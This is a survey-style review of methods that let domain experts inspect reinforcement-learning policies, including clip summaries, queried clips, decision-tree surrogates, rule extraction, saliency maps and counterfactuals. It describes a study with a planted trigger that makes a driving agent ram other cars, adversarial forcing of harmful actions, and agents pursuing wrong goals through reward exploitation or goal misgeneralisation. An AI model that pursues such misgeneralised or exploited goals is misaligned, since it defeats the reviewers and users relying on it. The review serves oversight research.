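No kind of summary worked for every agent. Scores measure the distance between participants' answers and the agents' records, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. On the question about practice, clips of infrequent states scored 0.00 for the unimpaired agent but 0.75 for the high-vision one. A mix of frequent and infrequent states scored 0.01 and 0.04 for the same two agents. Clips of minima alone made all three agents seem to fail equally. Including one clip of every type did not help either, and left participants less confident than any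 other summary did.

For the fear-water agent, no summary scored better than 0.44 on practice, partly because the scoring took the right answer from where each agent died. The fear-water agent never died in the river because it never went in, so a participant who correctly marked the river would have counted as wrong. But Sequeira and Gervasio report that participants thought the agent needed practice in all regions equally, so most had not found the specific problem. It would have been hard to find in any selection of clips, because an agent that avoids the river is never recorded failing to cross it, and the viewer has to notice that the attempts are missing.

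Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, choose examples from which a viewer could predict the rest of the policy. The best examples depend on how the viewer reasons, since some people may copy the action from the most similar example while others may work out what the agent wants and plan from there. In computer simulations, a summary designed for one way of reasoning usually worked worse with the other. In a study of 147 Mechanical Turk workers, people appeared to reason differently in a grid maze and in a simulated HIV treatment, and matching the summary to their reasoning sometimes improved their predictions. Overall predictability is a doubtful target for a safety review, though, because the version based on similar examples counts wrong predictions equally across all states outside the summary. A wrong prediction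 at an icy stop line therefore counts no more than one at any of thousands of dry stop lines.

### Letting the viewer ask

A pilot already knows that ice is dangerous and could ask to see how the agent handles it. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) present a system that lets viewers specify the behaviour they want to watch. They demonstrate it on an agent that drives a car in simulated motorway traffic.

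The system first records the agent over many simulated drives. A domain expert chooses a vocabulary of true-or-false descriptions, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car", and a program works out which are true in each frame. The viewer then uses drop-down menus to describe the first and last frames of the clip they want, and can add a condition on what happens in between. The motorway menus allow 30,000 queries.

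Suppose a viewer wants clips in which the car starts in lane 1, ends in lane 4 and stays behind another car throughout. The system translates the menu choices into a formula in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing how things change over time:

(lane 1 and behind) and next (behind until lane 4)

From the formula it builds an automaton, a simple machine that reads one frame at a time, keeps track of how much of the pattern it has matched, and signals when the match is complete. Here is a short invented recording:

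| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Behind a car | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The automaton reads forward and signals at frame 6, the earliest frame at which a matching clip can end. To find where the clip begins, the system runs a reversed automaton backwards from frame 6. This automaton stops at frame 3, where the car is in lane 1 and behind another car. The viewer sees frames 3 to 6, and the search resumes at frame 7. The system reads each frame at most twice per match. In a test of ten queries, the search took about 0.2 seconds on average.

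The search uses no Q-values, so the agent's mistaken estimates can't keep it from finding the ice. But the vocabulary has to include ice, and the recordings have to contain some. If a query returns nothing, either the policy never behaves that way or the simulator never produced the situation. A query can also exclude the failures an expert wants to see. One participant added a destination lane to a query to see whether the agent would fail to get there, and the experimenter had to explain that the system shows only clips that satisfy the query. A pilot who asks for runs that begin on ice and end before the stop line will likewise see only successful stops, and should instead specify the ice and leave the ending open.

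### Finding a planted fault

Amitai and colleagues first checked whether people without training in logic could use the menus. Forty people recruited through the online platform Prolific matched queries to clips and to written descriptions. They got about 90% right on four of the six questions, where guessing would give 25%. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

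The second study came closer to an inspection. In its main task, an agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, then began trying to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students, all with at least one course in AI or machine learning, looked for the trigger. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five could page through 40 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. They saw two clips of the fault, proposed explanations and then checked these with their system. The exact trigger earned three points, and a partly correct answer earned one.

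| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before checking | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score after checking | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Exact trigger in final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average number of clips watched while checking | 30 | 47 |

Four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users had the right trigger among their first guesses, but three of those four then replaced it with a vaguer answer. They could not request the clips that would have tested their guess. Some also complained that the clips showed moments close to a crash but not the events that led to it. ASQ-IT users could request clips of cars in lane 2 that were not above another car and see whether those cars drove normally.

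The comparison favours ASQ-IT because its menus contained the exact terms that defined the fault. Viewers could not have searched for a fault triggered by a certain speed, and participants in the usability study had asked for speed to be added. The groups were also tiny and started from different scores, and one of the researchers conducted every interview. Still, the students' difficulties show why a fixed summary is a poor way to test a suspicion, even one it helped to raise. Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS for an overview and then using queries. They also propose adding methods such as reward decomposition, which splits an expected reward into its parts, because clips alone don't show why the agent acted.

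### Summaries for teams of agents

With several agents, a reviewer also has to see how they work together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises the behaviour of teams in which each agent has its own policy and sees only its surroundings. The summary is a diagram in which each point is a completed task, labelled with the agents that did it, and an arrow connects two tasks if one had to come before the other. For example, if robot 1 clears a road, robot 2 puts out a fire, and both then lift a victim together, arrows lead from the road and the fire to the lift. No arrow connects the road and the fire, because their order is unknown.

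The diagrams are compact: in a simulated rescue with nine agents and seven tasks, each averaged about eight points and eight arrows, while a set of separate graphs for the agents, covering 100 runs, needed 534 points. But each diagram covers only one run, so someone must choose which to show. The study's interface showed the three most frequent plans from 100 runs. In the nine-agent rescue, all 100 runs produced different diagrams, so any three would leave out 97. Choosing by frequency would also tend to leave out rare plans, such as one in which two robots obstruct each other.

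Twenty people recruited through university mailing lists answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries, compared with 3.1 with the separate graphs. The questions asked which robots could do a task, which were most likely to, and whether one task always came before another. Another 21 people, recruited in the same way, read answers to questions such as when certain robots do a task or why they don't, and used them to predict the robots' behaviour. They predicted it significantly better when the answers included conditions that "may" apply as well as those that must. The comparison method left out the uncertain conditions, so a large improvement is unsurprising.

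### Who watched the clips

These ten studies recruited 530 participants, 476 of them crowd workers and 54 through universities. None took part as an expert in the agent's task. That hardly matters for Frogger, since anyone who has learned the rules can judge how the agent plays. In the HIV simulation, Lage and colleagues disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the medical measurements, so a doctor's knowledge would have been little help.

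A pilot would probably ask better questions than a crowd worker, because the pilot knows which conditions cause accidents, but that experience could also mislead. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that some of their participants misjudged the agents because they already had ideas about how a normal player behaves, and a pilot has far stronger ideas about how aircraft should move. After watching an agent make five smooth stops on dry concrete, a pilot may assume that it would also slow down for ice, as a human who brakes that well would, unless a structured review makes the pilot check.

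## Rewriting a policy as rules that an expert can check

Clips and queries show an expert what a policy did in particular runs, while rules cover every state, including those that no run has reached. If the taxiing policy were written as a set of rules, a pilot could look up the braking force on ice even if no recording included ice. A neural network contains no such rules, so researchers train a second, readable model, called a surrogate policy, to imitate it. The surrogate is usually a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state (such as whether the stop line is less than 30 metres away) that lead to an action. Each question and each final action is a node, and the final actions are also called leaves.

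### VIPER, step by step

The simplest way to get a tree is to record the network's states and actions and fit a tree to them. But a tree that brakes slightly late is soon closer to the line, and moving faster, than the network ever was, so the recordings contain no examples of what to do there. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) produced about 40,000 imitations of trained networks and found that this simple copying worked less well than methods that let the imitator act during training.

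VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced, is the origin of many later methods of this kind. It works in rounds:

1. The network acts in the simulator, and the program records each state with the network's action.
2. The program draws a training set from the record, picking states more often if a wrong action there would cost more.
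3. A standard algorithm fits a tree to the training set.
4. The tree acts in the simulator, and the network labels each state the tree visits with the action it would have taken itself.
5. The program adds these examples to the record and returns to step 2. After the last round, it keeps the best tree.

For the video game Pong, the team ran 80 rounds of ten games each. The weight in step 2 is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

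V(s) is the total future reward if the network follows its own policy from state s, and the second term is the Q-value of the worst action. The difference is the most future reward that a single wrong action could lose. If the network always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this is the same as the HIGHLIGHTS importance score from the previous section. In the taxiing example, the occupied runway scored 60 and the ice scored 1, so if the aircraft met both equally often, the training set would contain 60 times as many examples of the runway. VIPER therefore has the same weakness as HIGHLIGHTS, because the tree gets the fewest examples of dangers that the network's Q-values do not reflect.

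When the Q-values are accurate, the weights make trees much smaller. VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes for a perfect score in Pong, while a tree from the same procedure without weights needed 7,967.

### What the team could prove about the tree

A tree cuts the space of possible states into boxes and assigns one action to each box. If the equations of motion are simple enough, a program called a solver can search all the boxes for a starting state that leads to failure. The solver may prove that there is none, even though the number of states is infinite.

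Bastani and colleagues did this for a simplified Pong in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle. VIPER produced a tree of 31 nodes that played perfectly in test games, but the solver found a starting state near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. From this case, the researchers identified the region of states that caused the problem and added one question at the top of the tree to select a safer action there. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took about five seconds.

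The other proofs covered less. In cart-pole, a task in which a cart moves to keep a pole upright, the team used simplified equations to prove that a three-node tree keeps the pole up for the first ten time steps. They also tried to prove that the cart and pole always settle back into balance, but neither the tree nor the network had this property, despite their perfect scores, so the team had to imitate a conventional controller instead. For the full Pong game they had no equations of motion, so they could only calculate how far a state can shift before the tree's action changes. That took about three seconds per state. An existing tool for checking neural networks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

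A proof is also only as reliable as the equations it uses. A solver could prove that a braking tree always stops the aircraft before the line, but if the equations assume too much grip on ice, the aircraft may still slide past it.

### Reading what will act, or reading a copy

In the simplified Pong game, the tree failed from a starting state where the original network did not, and the team could not tell whether the network failed from others. The fault and its repair are real only if the tree controls the paddle. If the network controls it, the fault is a false alarm, and the proof about the repaired tree does not apply to the network.

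When a tree only explains a network, every conclusion an expert draws from the tree depends on fidelity, the share of states in which the two choose the same action. A fidelity of 99% leaves 10 mismatches in an episode of 1,000 steps, but it doesn't show which states they occur in. If dangerous states make up 0.5% of visits, the episode contains five of them, and all five could be among the mismatches. If the mismatches were instead spread evenly, one would occur in a dangerous state only about once in 20 episodes.

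One remedy is to measure fidelity separately in dangerous states, which a domain expert would have to define. If the tree and the network agree in all 300 of 300 independently chosen dangerous states, the mismatch rate there is below about 1% with 95% confidence. At five dangerous states per episode, that takes 60 episodes, and more in practice because states from the same episode resemble each other.

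High fidelity does not guarantee good performance either. Bastani and colleagues give an example that is essentially a corridor, in which the agent has 300 steps. A prize of 300 points is behind a side door near the left end, and a slightly smaller one is at the right end. An agent that always walks left agrees with the best policy everywhere except at the door, so it walks past the prize and earns nothing. An agent that always walks right disagrees with the best policy almost everywhere but earns more than 299 points.

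A surrogate's fidelity to a trained agent does not always predict how well it plays. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a surrogate for the game Ms. Pac-Man that played badly despite a fidelity of 82.9%, and a decision tree for Road Runner that played better than the network it imitated with a fidelity of only 54.7%. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a related problem in networks that predict numbers, where some surrogates matched the network closely but predicted worse than simple linear models fitted directly to the data.

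A tree that will be deployed therefore needs its own tests. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree that imitated a smooth pole-balancing controller matched it well on recorded states. When the tree controlled the cart itself, it rapidly switched the direction of the force, which would wear out a real motor.

### A gear table for control engineers

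Laflamme and colleagues meant to deploy the readable version of their gearbox policy instead of the network. From each of 34 trained networks they fitted trees of depth 1 to 20, where depth is the largest number of questions on the way to an action. They then converted a tree of depth 3 into the 30-entry table described earlier. To do this, they collected all the thresholds at which the tree divides each input. There were two for the car's speed, four for the engine's speed and one for the pedal, so the table has

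(2 + 1) × (4 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 30

entries. The tree itself has at most eight leaves, so the table repeats itself a good deal, but control engineers already know how to install and test tables. It would also supply in full the mapping from states to actions that Ribeiro and colleagues want applicants to present.

On the training cycle, the table's tree reached 40.9 miles per gallon, so translating the network into a readable form lost nearly three quarters of its fuel-economy gain over the standard controller. The tree followed the speed curve better than both the network and the standard controller, with no speed faults. Deeper trees lost less, and from a depth of about nine they performed consistently like their networks, but their tables have more entries to check. Laflamme's slides *Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* (February 2024) reported that 5 was the smallest depth at which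 a tree beat the standard controller on fuel and faults in every driving cycle.

The team tested the table by driving the simulated car with it, first in their own setup and then in the original simulation software, which uses the table every two milliseconds instead of every half second. They have not tried it in a real vehicle. Some of the researchers work at Bosch Engineering, but the team reports no trial in which engineers who had not built the table searched it for faults. The team noticed the odd downshift to fifth gear themselves and suggest changing the entry to eighth and checking that this helps, but they report no such test. The table is short enough to read, but nobody knows how many of its faults an independent engineer would catch.

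### LEGIBLE and the rules a policy should have learned

Besides reading the rules, experts can help by saying how decisions in different situations should relate to each other. They often know this even when they don't know the best decision in any of those situations. For instance, rotating a whole maze by 90 degrees should rotate the best move by 90 degrees as well. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) uses such relations to test policies, in a method called LEGIBLE.

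The program first extracts rules from the policy's behaviour. It records 600 episodes, sorts the values of each input into intervals, and estimates which inputs matter most for each action. A rule-learning algorithm then searches for conditions under which the policy takes or avoids an action. The program keeps a rule only if it is right at least 90% of the time and applies in at least 1% of cases. One rule from a Pac-Man game was to avoid going north if there is a wall to the north.

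The expert's relations then turn each rule into a family of similar rules. Rotation produces the same rule for east, south and west. In simulated motorway driving, the relations extend a rule about one nearby vehicle to the others, and turn a rule about changing to the left lane into one about changing to the right.

Finally, the program runs the policy again and enforces the whole family of rules. If exactly one rule demands an action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the program blocks the actions that the rules forbid, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value. The program reports a weakness only if enforcing the rules significantly raises the reward, since this suggests that the policy learned the right decision in one situation but failed to carry it over to related ones. In two Pac-Man levels, agents did better when the program stopped them from walking into walls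 in directions where there was no food. They had learned to avoid these moves in some directions, but in others only under unnecessary conditions.

Tappler and colleagues tested five policies in each of six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks. Between 5% and 16% of the rule families revealed a weakness, depending on the task. The low end of this range is weak evidence because the significance threshold was 5%, so rules that found no real weakness could still pass the test up to 5% of the time. Randomly generated rules also revealed more weaknesses than the expert's relations in three of the driving tasks, but fewer in the other eight environments.

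The gains in reward are more convincing. The team combined the helpful rules and enforced them together, without retraining the network. As a comparison, they trained the original policies for twice as long. The average rewards in five of the eleven environments were:

| Environment | Original policy | Trained twice as long | Original policy with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small level | 1,024 | 1,018 | 1,269 |
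| Pac-Man, full-size level without capsules | 785 | 796 | 1,195 |
| Motorway, fast version | 48 | 74 | 194 |
| Roundabout | 361 | 499 | 777 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |

The rules beat the extra training in all eleven environments, though only barely at the intersection.

LEGIBLE needs a good decision to start from. If the taxiing policy brakes too late on every icy surface, there is no correct rule about ice to extend. The relations can also be wrong. Left and right are interchangeable in the motorway simulation, but in many countries the law treats overtaking on the left differently from overtaking on the right. Because LEGIBLE tests for a higher average reward, it can't detect a weakness in anything the reward leaves out, such as the gearbox's constant shifting. *ORCAID* (2026) extends the approach to agents with continuous states and actions, such as a braking force between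 0 and 100%, by mirroring rules and overriding the policy with them.

### Graphs with risk estimates

A graph can show how one situation leads to another, which a list of rules does not. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) groups similar states into nodes, labels each node in plain English, and draws arrows for the agent's actions with the probability of each transition. Each node also has estimates of the future reward and the future cost of safety violations. If the agent has a separate safety policy that can take over, the arrows also show which policy made most of the decisions there.

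A developer can use the risk estimates to find weak points. Forcing an agent to take harmful actions in the states that the graph marked as risky lowered its safety score by about 72% at an attack rate of 50%. Adding a safeguard that replaces any action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold made the agent considerably safer without retraining.

However, the graphs are rather inaccurate. They predicted 63.4% of an undisturbed agent's actions, but only 31.7% to 34.3% of the actions of the three agents with safety mechanisms. The risk estimates had typical errors of 33% to 63%. Averaging within a node can also hide a dangerous state. If 99 states in a node have a risk of 0.01 and one has a risk of 0.9, the node's average risk is about 0.02.

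The researchers recruited 270 students and online workers, who watched videos of an agent navigating around obstacles and read one of three kinds of explanation. For agents with safety mechanisms, participants answered 77.4% of questions correctly with the full graphs, 73.7% with graphs that lacked the risk estimates, and 68.9% with the estimates alone. For unprotected agents under attack, they answered 60.4% correctly with either kind of graph, so the risk estimates did not improve accuracy in the more dangerous case. Averaged over the three protected agents, 81% of people with the full graphs picked the safer of two agents, compared with 84% of those whose graphs lacked the risk estimates.

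### Turning sentences back into rules

Many experts would probably rather read sentences than graphs, but a fluent description can be wrong without anyone noticing. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by turning the text back into rules that a computer can test. One of the paper's agents, at the telecoms company Ericsson, adjusts the tilt of mobile-phone antennas in a simulator. An engineer can ask when the agent tilts an antenna upwards, and the answer lists conditions such as low throughput together with low signal strength.

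A language model translates the question into a database search, but a fixed template writes the answer because the three language models tried for that step left out information. The program then converts the answers for all actions into rules. It measures how many conditions the text contains, how many appear under more than one action, how many recorded states no condition covers, how often the rules match the agent, and how much reward the rules earn when used in its place.

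With five or six levels per input, from very low to very high, the rules matched the agents about 80% of the time across four tasks. The match was about 92% in MountainCar, where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, and the rules reached the goal in some episodes. The rules failed at cart-pole and at landing a simulated spacecraft, and Terra and colleagues attribute the failures to a few wrong actions in critical states. For the antennas, the network scored 11.1 points and the rules did almost as well. Simpler rules with a fidelity of 70% scored 10.9, higher than the 10.1 scored by rules with a fidelity of 80%.

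The most worrying result for a safety review is that leaving out rare states raised the description's average fidelity. The program groups similar states and can omit the least common ones. Average fidelity was 67.4% when it kept only the most common 70% in each group and 63.1% when it kept everything, because a description that has to fit every state becomes vague. Terra and colleagues conclude that the rare cases are most likely outliers. In a taxiing policy, however, they might be states from icy mornings, and a developer who selects the description with the highest average fidelity would leave them out.

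### What readability costs

Trees for harder tasks are often too large to read. VIPER's tree for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can always trace the questions that led such a tree to an action, but can't work through a deep tree themselves. Kohler and colleagues measure these two kinds of readability separately, using the time a computer takes to choose an action and the size of the whole program. Trees did well on time, but a compact neural network could beat a tree on size. The distinction matters when deciding whether to use a tree for review at design time or for explanation at run time. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves needs only ten questions per decision, which suits an end user asking about one action. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each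 leaf needs eight and a half hours. That is feasible in a certification project, though the reviewer's attention may well flag long before the end.

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, make trees smaller by removing the branches that the agent uses least. They undo a cut if the average reward falls too far, because some rarely used branches turned out to be crucial. One of their trees for landing a spacecraft kept 87% of its reward when they cut it from 1,024 leaves to 32. But an average is a weak safeguard here too. If ice appears in one run in 1,000 and removing the ice branch lowers the reward by 500 points in that run, the average falls by only half a point, and the cut would probably pass the check.

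An expert can't check even a short tree without knowing what its questions refer to. In a study for *ReShap* (2026), people worked with a tree whose inputs had names such as "Feature 2" and values such as 6909.615. A pilot could follow such a tree to the correct leaf without being able to judge whether the action was sensible. VIPER's Pong tree avoided this problem because its inputs were the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle instead of pixels. Engineers can also build the agent on named concepts, which the next section discusses. Even familiar words can mean different things to the expert and the program. Terra and colleagues note that an expert may call a signal's quality high above 13 decibels, while their program might set the threshold at 10 because that separates the agent's actions better. The text would then match the agent more closely but mislead the expert.

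The loss of performance varies widely between tasks. Ringer and Tokic's trees, which had at most 1,024 leaves, nearly matched the networks on simple control problems, and in one version of the spacecraft task the tree scored 233 against the network's 149. But on HalfCheetah, the tree earned 5,023 and the network 8,898. Kohler and colleagues also found tasks where a more readable policy lost no reward, but none of their small policies could solve the game Seaquest, whose state has 180 numbers.

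One option is to train the tree directly, so that it doesn't have to imitate a network faithfully. The usual training methods make many tiny adjustments, but a tiny change to one of the tree's yes-or-no questions usually changes no decision, so it gives no sign of which way to adjust the question. SYMPOL, introduced by Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, avoids this problem by calculating the adjustments as if the answers varied smoothly, while the tree that acts keeps its yes-or-no questions. A neural network estimates future rewards during training but plays no part in choosing actions afterwards. The trees performed about as well as neural networks in most of the test tasks. They averaged about 50 nodes out of a possible 255, according to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026).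 This seems the best option for a task that a small tree can handle, because the expert can read the exact rules the agent will follow.

For harder tasks, explaining only the limits on the network may be more practical than making the network itself readable. A shield is a program that blocks actions whose risk is too high. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) splits the explanation of a shield into small trees, because a single tree would be too large. At design time, one tree sorts states into safe, critical, dangerous and unsafe. In the paper's example, a distance of 3 to 10 metres from an obstacle is critical. At run time, a second tree gives the permitted actions (below 5 metres, only braking), and a third can show how a forbidden action would lead to a collision. The network still chooses among the permitted actions, so it should keep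 most of its performance. A pilot could check the distances without understanding the network. But the shield calculates its risks from a model of the environment, and if that model overestimates grip on ice, the distances will be too short.

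## Finding wrong inputs, wrong goals and false predictions

A policy can choose the right action for a bad reason. It may learn to rely on an input that merely matched the important one during training, or to pursue something that merely coincided with the intended goal there. An agent that plans ahead may also base its choices on predictions that can't come true. Clips of good behaviour tend to hide these faults, because the behaviour stays good until conditions change.

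### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that influenced an action. One way to make a map is to blur a small patch of the image, measure how much the network's output changes, and repeat this for every patch. Other methods mask whole objects or calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

An expert knows which inputs should matter. In Pong, a player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, so the ball should matter most. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) tested agents that played Pong well. When the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible without changing how it played, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play. Most experts would probably have accepted the agents' saliency maps, which highlighted the ball and both paddles.

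The game's built-in opponent follows the ball up and down with a small delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are more than 99% correlated. An agent can therefore return the ball by copying the opponent. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide.

The researchers discovered this by building a policy from named concepts. The policy first converts the image into a list of objects with properties such as position, size and colour. Fixed functions then calculate relations between the objects, such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns to play from these quantities, and VIPER, the method described in the previous section, converts the network into a decision tree that plays in its place. Every test in the tree therefore uses named quantities. The tree for Pong chose its action from the vertical distance between the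 two paddles and made little use of the ball. A saliency map can't show this, because it marks which pixels matter but not what the network computes from them.

Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem by removing the opponent from the list of objects, and the resulting agent could play whether or not the opponent was visible. With some human guidance of this kind, the readable, concept-based agents scored at least as well as conventional image-based ones in all nine Atari games tested.

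However, the researchers both read the tree and played the expert who corrects it, so the case doesn't show how often an outside expert would notice such a fault. They also took the objects' positions from the game's memory, almost without error. When they simulated a detector that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest slightly, neural networks using the same concepts still learned comparable policies in every game except one. Errors from a camera on a foggy taxiway would probably be less evenly spread. A tree can also show that a policy relies on something only if someone has listed it as a concept.

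### Stories that experiments did not confirm

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, had already warned against reading too much into saliency maps. The 90 papers they searched used such maps to support 46 claims about agents. Only three of those claims had further experimental evidence. Some of the 46 were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy.

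They then tested three explanations of their own that the maps seemed to support, using versions of two games in which they could move objects or change the score directly. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. In Amidar, the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies.

| Game | Story suggested by the maps | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | The agent aims at gaps in the wall | Moved the bricks sideways, along with the gap | The highlighting of the gap became stronger or weaker depending on its position |
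| Amidar | The agent uses the displayed score to find its way | Reset, randomised, froze or counted down the score | The agent played worse, to varying degrees, but the highlighting hardly changed |
| Amidar | The agent notices enemies that come close | Moved enemies closer and further away | The highlighting did not depend on distance |

An agent that had learned to aim at gaps should respond to a gap wherever it is, so the first result counts against that story. The third story did not even describe the maps correctly. Across 1,000 frames of play, an enemy's distance had no consistent relationship with how strongly it was highlighted, although viewers had the impression that nearby enemies were highlighted more.

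A good player has no need to look at the displayed score, so an expert who saw it highlighted would have been right to object. The agent did play worse when the researchers altered the score, so the map had revealed a real dependence. But it could not show how the agent used the score or how badly a given change would affect its play. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining. In a certification review, a map would be a reason to run an experiment. If it highlights the sky above the taxiway, for example, the developer can change the sky and see whether the policy brakes differently.

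### The agent that could not see its own ship

A counterfactual state is a version of the current state with the smallest change that makes the policy choose a different action. For a state s in which the policy chooses action a, it is a state s′ such that

π(s′) = a′, where a′ ≠ a and s′ is as close to s as possible

Suppose the taxiing policy brakes gently 40 metres from the stop line and would brake hard if the aircraft were 12 metres closer. From this, the pilot learns how distance affects the decision. If no change in friction alone makes the policy brake harder, the pilot learns that it does not use friction. Because the policy has only three inputs, a program can search for input changes that alter the braking.

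An image has thousands of pixels, and most changes to them produce pictures that could never occur. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) therefore trains neural networks to draw the altered image. The first network compresses the image into a short code. A second is trained to predict the agent's action from the code, and the first is trained to make that prediction fail, so the code loses the information that determines the action. A third network redraws the image from the code and the agent's action probabilities. Replacing these probabilities with ones that favour another action should then change only the parts of the image that matter for the choice. A fourth network keeps the new probabilities close to ones the agent could produce.

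The team tested the images on Space Invaders, in which the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen and shoots at approaching aliens. They trained one agent normally and another with the ship hidden from its input. The second agent needed 160 million game steps to reach an average score almost the same as the first agent's. They had also tried hiding half the screen or the enemy fire, but viewers could easily notice the effects on play.

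Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. The researchers told them that one agent had a faulty sensor and asked which agent it was and what it could not see: the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. Participants then looked at ten altered states per agent, noted what each agent seemed to pay attention to, and answered again while looking at a chart of their notes. Half saw the generated images, and the other half saw real frames from the game, chosen from 25 million as the closest match in which the agent acted differently.

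| | Generated images (30 people) | Closest real frames (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the faulty agent after the video | 57% | 63% |
| Picked the faulty agent after the explanations | 90% | 47% |
| Also named the hidden object | 60% | 17% |

Random guessing would pick both the right agent and the right object 12.5% of the time, so the real frames barely helped. Even among 25 million frames, the closest match often differed in many irrelevant ways, and in some matches the ship had moved, which hid the fault. The generated images looked slightly less realistic than the game but changed less. Both groups had the chart, so it can't explain the difference between them.

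The task was easier than a certification review because participants knew that exactly one agent was faulty and chose the fault from a list of four. A pilot who inspects a single policy doesn't know whether it has a fault, and might attribute an odd-looking image to the program that drew it.

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) later tested Olson's method by feeding its images back to the two Space Invaders agents, which chose the intended action only 18% and 17% of the time. Huber and colleagues think the images still helped people because the method leaves irrelevant objects unchanged. Participants could notice that the ship never moved in the images for the faulty agent. The images were therefore good evidence of what the agent ignored, even though they rarely showed what would have changed its action.

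Huber's team treated the problem as image translation, like turning pictures of horses into pictures of zebras. Their program sorts game frames by the action the agent takes and learns to turn a frame from one group into a frame from another. When shown the generated frames, the same two agents took the intended action 70% and 53% of the time.

Huber and colleagues also ran a harder test with three Pac-Man agents that had learned from different rewards and so played differently. They analysed the answers of 81 Mechanical Turk workers, who had to name the object that mattered most to each agent. The average score out of three was 0.8 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with Olson's and 1.65 with the new ones. But the counterfactuals did not help the workers choose the agent that would survive longer or score more. Huber and colleagues suggest that this also requires knowing the game well enough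 to judge which strategy suits which purpose. For example, people often assume that a Pac-Man agent that survives longer will score more, although an aggressive one can earn more by eating ghosts. Domain experts should have that knowledge, but the study didn't include any. Saulières reports that counterfactual methods remain uncommon in this field.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

A badly chosen reward can give an agent the wrong goal. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues found that their agents stayed at the bottom and punched monkeys. After the researchers added a reward for getting closer to the joey, the agent completed the level. Anyone who knows the purpose of the game can spot this fault in a single clip.

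A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and it is much harder to notice. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it with CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns points only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" led to the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

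A test score can hide the fault. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat experiment in which the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels where it had been moved. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the agent's score is weak evidence of even partial success. The coin is often on the way, so an agent can run into it by accident.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by two conditions. The agent earns little reward in the new environment, and its behaviour fits the pursuit of some goal better than it fits a policy without one:

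p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

Here τ is the observed sequence of states and actions. The left side is the probability that an agent pursuing a goal would behave this way, averaged over many possible goals. The right side is the same probability averaged over policies that pursue no goal. In a small grid world, one policy went efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, and the calculation gave a 99.99% probability that it was pursuing a goal. For another policy, which got stuck when its starting point moved, the probability was about 7%. The calculation is not feasible in large environments, so in practice a person has to judge whether odd behaviour looks purposeful.

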